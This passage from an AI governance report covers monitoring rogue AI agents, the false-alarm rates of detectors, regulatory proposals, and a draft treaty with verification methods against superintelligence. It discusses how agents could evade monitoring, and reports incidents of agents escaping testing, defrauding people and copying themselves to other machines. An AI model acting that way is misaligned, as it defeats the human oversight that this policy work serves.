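An agent may also identify itself by accident. One interviewee suggested that agents favour certain kinds of domain name and cloud provider, or put misplaced emojis in routine system checks. *Signals in the Noise* proposes a shared collection of such habits but says that a single anecdote about emojis doesn't justify much effort. It describes looking for intruders that repair the flaw they came in through, to keep rivals out, as more promising. Human criminals sometimes do this too, so the repair alone would not show that an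 AI agent was responsible.

### Network records, payments and state intelligence

Network companies hold records that could show an agent contacting model providers or appearing on new machines. British internet companies already have to keep records for a year. *Signals in the Noise* suggests finding out whether the law would allow analysts to study anonymous totals from these records. Totals protect people's privacy better than full records, but are less likely to reveal one unusual machine.

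Monitoring payments is most useful when an agent rents a lot of hardware. A single busy agent may spend too little to be noticed. The study estimates that it could produce 5 million tokens, or fragments of text, a day for about $75, or roughly $27,000 a year. A bank would have little reason to distinguish that from a small company's software bill. Cryptocurrency leaves public records, but they don't show whether a person or an AI system controls the account. An agent that steals computing power may make no payments at all, although the machine's owner might notice a larger bill.

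Banks share signs of fraud with one another without revealing all their data, and cloud and AI companies could do something similar. The study recommends a voluntary arrangement on the grounds that a compulsory one is politically unlikely. But one of its interviewees called voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would work. Both judgments may be right, in which case independent monitors will get very little of the companies' data.

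Intelligence agencies could collect much more by intercepting communications, inspecting satellite images of data centres, and combining these with energy and financial records. But an agency may be unable to warn a foreign hospital without revealing how it learned of the danger, and outsiders cannot easily check its claims. These agencies also tend to look for foreign enemies, and might miss a system in one of their own government's departments whose behaviour is drifting from what was intended.

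To reduce this dependence, *Signals in the Noise* proposes an international monitoring organisation that would rely mainly on open sources. It would have no power to regulate, and would work with national AI safety institutes that already have some access to companies. The study estimates that it would cost about $50 million over the first two or three years. That seems small compared with the cost of a serious incident, but the funding would not give the organisation access to the private records where the best evidence is likely to be.

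### When most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 10,000 computing sites and five of them secretly run forbidden systems. A screening method flags 95 per cent of illicit sites and 2 per cent of the others.

| Type of site | Number | Flagged on average |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 5 | 4.75 |
| Innocent | 9,995 | 199.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 205 |

Only about 2 per cent of the alerts are real. The method is fairly accurate, but innocent sites so far outnumber illicit ones that even a small error rate produces many more false alerts than true ones. The method would also miss at least one of the five illicit sites about 23 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real ones could easily be worse if operators disguised their activity.

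Screening still raises an inspector's chance of finding an illicit site, from one in 2,000 when picking at random to about one in 43 when picking among flagged sites. A second check with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would leave about 4.5 illicit sites and four innocent ones. Two methods that both depend on electricity use would probably do much worse, because the same refrigerated warehouse could trigger a false alarm in both.

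How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. A 2 per cent chance that an alert is real could justify a phone call or a request for records, but hardly a raid or cutting off a site's electricity. Rahman counts 18 visits a year under the former American–Russian nuclear inspections. At that rate, inspectors would need more than eleven years to follow up 205 alerts.

False alarms also accumulate. Suppose the monitor that catches 5 per cent of a rogue agent's actions wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a harmless agent's. The chance of flagging a harmless agent at least once is then 9.5 per cent over 100 actions and 63 per cent over 1,000. Waiting for a second alert lowers the chance of a false alarm over 100 actions to about 0.5 per cent and still catches 96 per cent of rogue agents in that span. However, it delays detection of a rogue agent from the twentieth action to the fortieth, on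 average.

All this assumes that defenders know what a rogue agent looks like. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that the security industry had tried for years to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and "never really succeeded at that". Lists of known attack patterns worked better, but they can't include the patterns of an attacker nobody has seen yet. Another interviewee still preferred anomaly detection for that reason. Better data would help settle this disagreement, and security teams could start by recording whether an attack seemed to involve AI. Most don't do this now, because it makes no difference to their immediate job of ending the attack.

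### The costs of watching

Most of the information in these records is about people who have done nothing wrong. Network data can reveal which clinic or political group somebody contacts, and payment data can reveal far more. Someone who has almost no online history because they value privacy may look like a fake identity created by an AI agent. In the screening example, each round would draw official attention to about 200 innocent sites.

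A government could also use the same monitoring system for other purposes. Tools that find unregistered computing sites might also find a newspaper's private servers, and tools that connect an AI agent's accounts might identify an anonymous dissident. Rules that limit searches and require officials to delete irrelevant data reduce the danger, but a later government could change those rules. Anyone who, like Mueller, worries about concentrated power has reason to object to the monitoring even if nobody intends to ban any model.

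Secrecy protects the methods but makes abuse and error harder to detect. If analysts publish every sign they look for, developers can design agents to avoid showing them, and a capable agent might avoid showing them without being designed to. If analysts publish nothing, outside researchers cannot test the methods or contribute to them. *Signals in the Noise* proposes publishing the general approach and sharing the detailed signs only with trusted specialists. This is probably sensible, though someone would have to decide whom to trust. The monitoring organisation would also hold sensitive data about AI companies, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

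Monitors also have to be careful with what companies say about their own systems. An alarming account of an AI system acting by itself can attract customers and investors, and a published safety test can serve as advertising. The study therefore recommends independent funding, mainly from charitable foundations, but these funders have their own priorities and are concentrated in the United States and Britain.

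### Harm that is fast and irreversible

Monitoring reduces harm only if people can detect the problem, understand it and respond before the damage is done. OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Palisade's agents could copy a model to another machine in under an hour.

An imperfect monitor gets many chances to notice slow damage, and a late response can still repair reversible damage, as when service is restored after a 13-hour outage. Neither advantage exists when one quick action does permanent harm. If an agent's third action releases a dangerous pathogen, the monitor that has a 99.4 per cent chance of noticing the agent within 100 actions has less than a 10 per cent chance of catching one of the first two, and somebody would still have to act at once.

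Automation shortens the delay. *Signals in the Noise* recommends that AI systems sort the incoming data, because human analysts cannot read it all, and that people judge the alerts. People still take minutes or days to decide. Removing them would speed up the response, but it would let a machine act on alerts that may be nearly all false. An automatic response also requires the power to block something, which the observer here may not have.

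Even perfect detection would not always help. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can see it, but nobody can recall the copies. The objection in *The Two Boundaries* is correct for this kind of harm, and a monitor can only warn whoever might be hurt next.

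## Rules for some systems and preparation for the rest

Some proposals for governing AI assume that many systems will remain outside any authority's control. They set rules for the developers, exporters or agents that an authority can regulate, and rely on utilities, hospitals and other likely victims to prepare for the systems it can't control.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, aims for "a modicum of order" and writes that nobody should expect governance to give "absolute control" over all AI development. Capabilities spread to developers too small for a state to track, and he estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. He would therefore govern only the frontier, where a few companies build the models and new dangers tend to appear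 first.

Under his plan, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses private organisations to write safety and security standards. A developer can choose to join one of these organisations, which then audits it once a year. In return, if somebody misuses the developer's model and hurts a third party, the developer is immune from tort claims (civil suits for damages). The developer loses this immunity if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the organisation withdraws its certificate.

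Developers might all pick the most lenient organisation. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent organisation's licence, which ends the immunity of every developer it certified. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax organisations. However, if one organisation certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

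The plan depends on developers wanting the immunity. Suppose a company expects a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $1 billion misuse case. Immunity is worth about $20 million a year to it, so it should join if certification costs less than that. A foreign developer with no American assets or a criminal group expects to pay nothing with or without immunity, so the incentive is weakest for some of the people most likely to cause trouble.

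Developers of open-weight models may have more to gain than other developers. Ball thinks ordinary liability law would hold them responsible almost regardless of how careful they were, because a closed version of the same model could always have had stronger safeguards. He suggests a private organisation could write separate standards for them, though it would have to certify models whose use nobody can monitor.

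The immunity does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI's foundation on 16 November 2026 over that incident and other alleged attacks, accusing it of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Certification under Ball's plan would not have protected a developer against a damages claim over its own tests.

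Ball is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He published the plan before he took that job, but OpenAI would benefit from it.

### Rules for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules that a developer could not opt out of. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier.

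One proposal is to regulate companies rather than models, because a model's training compute is a poor guide to its danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, and it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training compute is also hard to define. A law would have to say whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a run that crashed and started again. A company's annual spending changes more slowly, and legislators can understand it.

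A rule for companies can also cover behaviour that has little to do with any particular model, such as how staff protect secret algorithms or guard against sabotage by a colleague. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to a July 2026 essay in Lawfare, these models may be a source of some of the most serious future risks, and rules focused on deployment miss them.

An authority would enforce these rules through its power over the company, as it does with banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and describe a range from regular disclosures to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split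 would be fairly obvious.

The rules would not cover any developer behind the frontier. By Ball's estimate, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop this year might cost $100 million next year, and a company that built it then would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have "any very good answer" to this. If only a few smaller companies built the dangerous kind of model, a second rule could cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without cooperation between rival states. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse one measure without much reservation, a very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

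### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to match the openness of each release to the evidence that it is safe, much as DeepSeek later promised. Most models would stay free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, as with the medical records in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run it without receiving the weights.

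National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Each company now sets its own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the scores are only suggestive evidence that DeepSeek's model posed a similar risk, and no common standard existed for checking whether it did.

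Tiered release is mostly voluntary, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty, and it doesn't affect models that are already public. The weakest part is probably letting approved researchers download the weights. The Llama weights that leaked in 2023 had been shared only with researchers who requested them, as Bernardi and colleagues note. If 500 researchers each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 92 per cent. A sandbox avoids most of this risk because the weights stay with the developer.

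Özcan and colleagues also hope for weights that resist tampering. One method adds defences that are hard to remove by further training, and another encrypts the parameters so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Both are at an early stage. If neither works, the most capable models may never qualify for open release, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then go without them.

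### Export controls at chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The controls apply to companies that sell or provide controlled technology to foreigners. A government enforces them by refusing licences and prosecuting companies that go ahead anyway.

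Export controls work best on equipment that few companies can make. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how the United States and its allies have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on modern AI chips. Huawei's chip output remains a fraction of what the American-led industry produces. But Chinese chipmakers are using a gap in the 2022 rules to buy an older type of lithography machine and adapt it.

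Buyers who cannot import powerful chips can also get around the controls by renting remote access to them through the cloud, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance." A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring some of this access under export law and require cloud companies to check their customers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how controls have expanded since 2018 from chips to chipmaking machines, then to cloud services and, in 2026, to models.

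Models are the hardest of these to control. A Harvard Law Review blog essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic points out that nobody has settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Published weights have mostly stayed outside the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the American rule of January 2025 covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

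### Registers of AI agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register that would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would have contracts that software can read, and a program would check the agent's actions against those contracts and the law in force at the time. If an agent did damage, a court would know whom to hold responsible.

A government could make registration a condition of doing business, and companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Most commercial users would then have a good reason to register, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine and doesn't need those companies' services would not. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could help cause broad economic instability. These measures would not have affected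 the worm that Guan and colleagues built, because it gained access to machines by breaking into them.

The five proposals place duties on different people, so a government could adopt several at once. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) defends such a combination. He compares it to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence or be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone. The table shows whom each proposal could reach.

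| | Certification | Rules for large developers | Tiered release | Export controls | Agent register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company spending $5 billion a year on AI | If it opts in | Yes | When it publishes weights | When it sells abroad | If it wants its agents admitted |
| American start-up spending $50 million | If it opts in | No | When it publishes weights | When it sells abroad | If it wants its agents admitted |
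| Foreign developer | If it fears American lawsuits | If it does business in the country | If it agrees to the tiers | Through its supply of chips | If it wants its agents admitted |
| Criminal with a downloaded model | No | No | No | No | No, though some services could refuse its agents |

### Preparing for an attack on a power company

The main reason for societal adaptation is that criminals can use downloaded models. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing how far it spreads. In their account, developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider damage.

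Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a regional electricity company. It downloads a capable model and uses it to write convincing emails to the company's engineers. One engineer enters a password on a fake page. The gang uses the password to reach the software that controls the substations and cuts off power to a city with a large hospital. State-sponsored hackers have already caused blackouts in Ukrainian cities without AI, and a model could let much smaller groups carry out such attacks.

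Avoidance makes the gang less likely to attempt an attack. The company can remove its engineers' names and addresses from its website, so the model has less information to use. Governments can agree to trace and prosecute people who attack infrastructure, which makes an attack riskier even for a gang abroad.

If the gang sends the emails anyway, defences make them less likely to work. Software can warn the engineer that the page looks suspicious. The company can require a second employee to approve any command to a substation, so one stolen password isn't enough. It can also use AI to find and fix flaws in the control software, and other utilities can share what they learned from earlier attempts.

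If the power still goes out, the damage depends on how well the city has prepared. The hospital needs generators and fuel. The company can restart the grid faster if its crews have practised, and a compensation scheme can spread the losses.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose gangs make 100 attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If avoidance cuts attempts by 30 per cent, defence halves the success rate and remedies cut the damage from each success by 40 per cent, the total falls to 70 × 0.05 × $6 million, or $21 million. But if cheap models then make attempts five times as common, the total rises to $105 million. The calculation also overstates the benefit of avoidance, because a gang that finds one company hard to attack may choose another.

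Adaptation requires repeatedly forecasting risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they worked. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H anticipated the risk from AI tools that find software flaws, and funded work to protect infrastructure before those tools had spread. Putting a response into practice often takes the longest. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

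### What people can do in an adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". During this gap between frontier models and widely available ones, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer resembles the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, but Toner would also start preparing for capabilities that no model has yet, once somebody can clearly forecast them.

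Like Bernardi and colleagues, she thinks rules for the most advanced models of the day are more realistic than rules for a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She compares controlling a fixed capability to nuclear inspection if a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first have to watch a few enrichment plants, and eventually everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

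The best open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones in mid-2026. Suppose 10,000 organisations need a new defence, and every three months half of those still without it install it. After six months, 2,500 remain exposed, and after a year, 625 do. Six months' warning before the capability appears would therefore cut the number exposed by three-quarters.

Some measures can be completed in a few months. A utility can train its staff, and software companies can build a new model's ability to find flaws into the security tools their customers already use. Replacing old hospital equipment usually takes longer, and a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's suggestions, could take many years, so slow projects have to start from a forecast. Toner thought when she wrote that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported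 that its models were close to providing meaningful help. Her other suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, although she says she is not an expert in the field.

Rules that cover only some systems can do some good by lengthening the buffer, even if a model eventually spreads. In the example, if rules for large developers delayed an open release by three months, the number of exposed organisations would fall from 2,500 to 1,250 by the time attackers could download the model.

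Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats might arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also less hopeful about coping with a loss of control over AI systems, because people have long dealt with criminals who get better tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to institutions that gradually hand important decisions to AI. Their remedies include removing a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, but that only works while people still have the power to remove it.

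### Whether activity moves elsewhere

One objection to limited-scope rules is that developers and users will move to wherever the rules don't apply. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad export controls could cause this and make it harder to track where models go. Ball similarly worries that monitoring built into AI chips could drive some users into an underground market.

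A rule can fail even if only some of the projects it targets move abroad. Suppose a rule stops 60 equally risky projects at home, and each one that moves abroad becomes twice as dangerous. If 20 move, the rule still removes a third of the danger. If 30 move, it removes none, and if more than 30 move, it increases the danger.

The June order against Anthropic seems a natural case to study. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the same month. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. An August essay in Just Security predicts that ending American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese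 models without slowing China.

None of this shows that the order caused customers to switch to Chinese models. The 61 per cent figure doesn't measure a change in usage, and many customers may have chosen Chinese models because they were cheaper. GLM-5.2 must also have been nearly finished before the order, so the order can hardly have caused its development. Daily usage figures by country would be much better evidence. They would show whether foreign customers switched to Chinese models after 12 June, and whether most stayed with them after Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

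One reply is that some activities are hard to move. A customer can change models in an afternoon, but a company that trains frontier models needs chips, electricity and experienced staff, and export controls can restrict the chips. Light rules also give developers less reason to leave. A developer is unlikely to move abroad to avoid a yearly report, though it might to avoid a ban.

The places people move to may not stay open either. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's draft export controls as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, even if it doesn't plan to now. If several governments adopted similar rules, people would have fewer places to move to.

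Under Buytaert's test, a government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a ban would reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or distribution channel. By that standard, blocking the first model with a dangerous ability is easier to justify than blocking the fifth.

### Who bears the cost

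Companies that obey the rules pay for audits and accept delays, while companies outside the rules do neither. Buytaert adds that if only the largest companies can afford to comply, the rules may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. A $10 million compliance bill is 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 per cent of a $50 million one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan set their trigger high partly for this reason. That spares the start-up but doesn't help a large American company compete with a foreign one that isn't covered. To offset the burden, Ball's plan gives the company immunity from lawsuits, but victims then bear some of the losses, because they can't sue the developer and may never find the attacker. Ball suggests that the immunity could stop above some level of damage, such as $500 million. He also cites estimates that only about half the money paid in tort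 cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent under the American scheme for vaccine injuries. A compensation fund for AI misuse, paid for by the certified companies, might therefore treat victims better than lawsuits do.

Regulators could measure much of this by publishing what each covered company spends on compliance and how long its releases are delayed. They could also watch for companies that keep their spending just below the level that triggers the rules. With only five to ten companies at the frontier, though, it would take several years to tell a real effect from ordinary business decisions.

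### Harms without an adequate defence

Preparation works poorly against harm that spreads faster than people can respond. Suppose infections from an engineered virus double every five days, and vaccination begins 100 days after the first infection. By then, one case has become about a million. If earlier detection let vaccination begin 25 days sooner, there would be about 33,000 cases, which is still a disaster if the virus is deadly.

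Anderljung and Hazell conclude in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary. The paper on societal adaptation, which Anderljung co-wrote with Bernardi, presents adaptation as an addition to such restrictions. Toner also accepts temporary restrictions. The disagreement is mostly about whether restrictions could last.

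People who doubt that universal control is possible often point to how hard it was to control nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and notes that enforcement was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium. A published model has no equivalent ingredient, but an attack that uses the model may. Someone who wants to make a virus with a model's help still needs synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, and a government can control those without finding the model.

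Controlled trials could show how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, compared with the internet and older models. If it helps very little, even a short restriction may not be worthwhile. If it helps a lot, governments would need to test whether their defences work, for example by running outbreak exercises and sending DNA suppliers disguised orders for dangerous sequences. If a supplier filled one of these orders, that would be strong evidence that the buffer has been too short and that the model should stay closed until screening improves.

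## Proposals that still aim to control every system

Better defences and temporary restrictions suit dangers that people can survive and learn from. Some researchers expect advanced AI to produce a danger that people could not recover from. If they are right, governments would have to be able to control every system that could cause it before anyone builds the first one.

### Why partial control might not be enough

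*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI systems far more capable than people. The treaty defines a superintelligence as any AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers work at MIRI, as does Rahman, who tested the treaty's chip limit.

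Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can reliably give an AI model particular goals, or tell from its weights how it will act in situations unlike its training. A single superintelligent system with the wrong goals, built anywhere, might take power permanently. A regime that covers nine developers out of ten would therefore only delay the disaster until the tenth catches up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. An American-Chinese halt that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

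People who propose controlling every system don't think societal adaptation can make up for incomplete control. AI will probably make at least one kind of attack, perhaps with biological weapons, cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new ability first.

How convincing this is depends mostly on how likely the disaster seems. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but their answers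 are a weak guide to the true probability.

### What the draft treaty requires

The treaty would first limit training.

| Computation, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

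The ban starts well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Governments would then have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a registered, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips and use them remotely. This version of the draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which is one of Rahman's recommendations.

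The 16-chip limit is based on how long 16 H100s would take to perform 10²⁴ operations. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so they would need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
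| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For all but the very largest clusters, the target date in each row is about when a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. These dates come from an appendix, and the two-year target for the smallest clusters seems more realistic than the 120 days in the treaty's text.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. This looks feasible as long as the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. At the registered sites, inspectors would check that operators were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

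Limits on computation would become less effective if algorithms kept improving, so the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited work. Officials would interview former AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor, though tens of millions of people may know the basics.

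The halt could last for decades, but it would not cover every existing system. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many were already public. The treaty doesn't try to stop people from running those models, so its universal control applies to systems that nobody has built yet.

### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* examines what could make such a regime infeasible before governments decide they want it. Its author, Peter Barnett, also co-wrote the draft treaty, so he is looking for weaknesses in his own plan. He lists 15 such developments in four groups and judges how reversible each would be.

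| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Operators learn to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training, or gain ability by running for longer | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | |
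| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens to enforce the rules |

All five developments in the first column involve knowledge or files, which people can copy. Chips are easier to recover because they are physical objects, and governments can change their minds about inspections. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but this pattern makes them fairly plausible.

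The developments also make one another worse. For example, hidden chips matter more as algorithms improve, because training a dangerous model then takes fewer chips.

Barnett thinks governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. To contain it after training, authorities would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, and check what each was doing or which model it was using. If the model could do AI research, running it might produce better algorithms and so weaken the limits on training.

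His broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do so. Under this definition, governments would need to act before AI can automate much of AI research, which may happen well before superintelligence. The draft treaty relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models didn't obviously pose this danger. If newer models do, the treaty would need much more intrusive rules from the start.

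### Why nobody can prove they deleted a model

If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy, its government could not prove the deletion to a rival. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions along the way.

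Barnett describes verifiable deletion of a model's weights as an unsolved problem. Inspectors could examine the developer's disks, but they could not rule out a copy stored elsewhere. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help only partly, because someone might still extract the weights by measuring a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

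If two countries each had such a model, both might prefer a world in which neither did, but each would have reason to keep a copy in case the other did. Barnett's minimum response is to monitor what the developer runs and watch for stolen weights, though a copy might have got out before monitoring began.

His recommendations are therefore mostly about preparation:

- Governments should find existing chips, fight smuggling and require new chips to confirm their location before they will work. They should also encourage small users to rent computing through the cloud instead of buying chips.
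- They should keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections.
- They should pay for monitoring tools that can withstand attacks by a state.
- Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, their hardware and any incidents. Governments could also station inspectors at the companies.
- The United States and China should start exchanging information, such as the locations of their major data centres.

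None of these steps would halt AI development, and several would also support more modest rules. But they have drawbacks. For example, steering small users towards the cloud would make them more dependent on the few companies that own large data centres.

### How inspectors could check compliance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by RAND before peer review, break verification down into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that:

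1. a developer's declared work is what its chips really did;
2. that work obeyed the rules;
3. registered data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a hidden collection of scattered chips.

A cheat needs to evade inspectors on only one task and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in the first three tasks but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat would build a hidden data centre and have a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection.

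Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

Suppose a developer declares a permitted training run and gives the code, the data and some intermediate results to a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and checks that the results roughly match. The power sensors show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did. The inspecting country supplies and guards the secure computer, and the inspected country controls what information leaves it. Inspectors could then learn that a run broke the rules without taking a copy of the model.

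Much of this technology either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a capable state. Security features inside chips have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying that a chip is trustworthy. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid that cost, but both sides would have to be sure that the devices contained no spying tools or back doors.

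Human sources could start detecting secret projects sooner. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a project, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one would expose it (1 − 0.7³). The real chance would probably be lower, because a government that picked unusually loyal staff would weaken all three at once.

Baker and colleagues also have a less ambitious target than the draft treaty, focusing on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the treaty's limit. Methods that can detect such a run might miss one just over the limit.

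The two groups also disagree about the long term. Baker and colleagues think preventing a fixed capability indefinitely is probably unviable, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production and research experiments might delay that spread further, but at a high cost. Their position is closer to Toner's adaptation buffer than to a halt lasting decades.

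### What nuclear arms control shows

The nuclear precedent is best evidence that rivals will accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them in the START I treaty despite their distrust, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. A government that calls data centre inspections unthinkable has probably accepted something similar for nuclear material.

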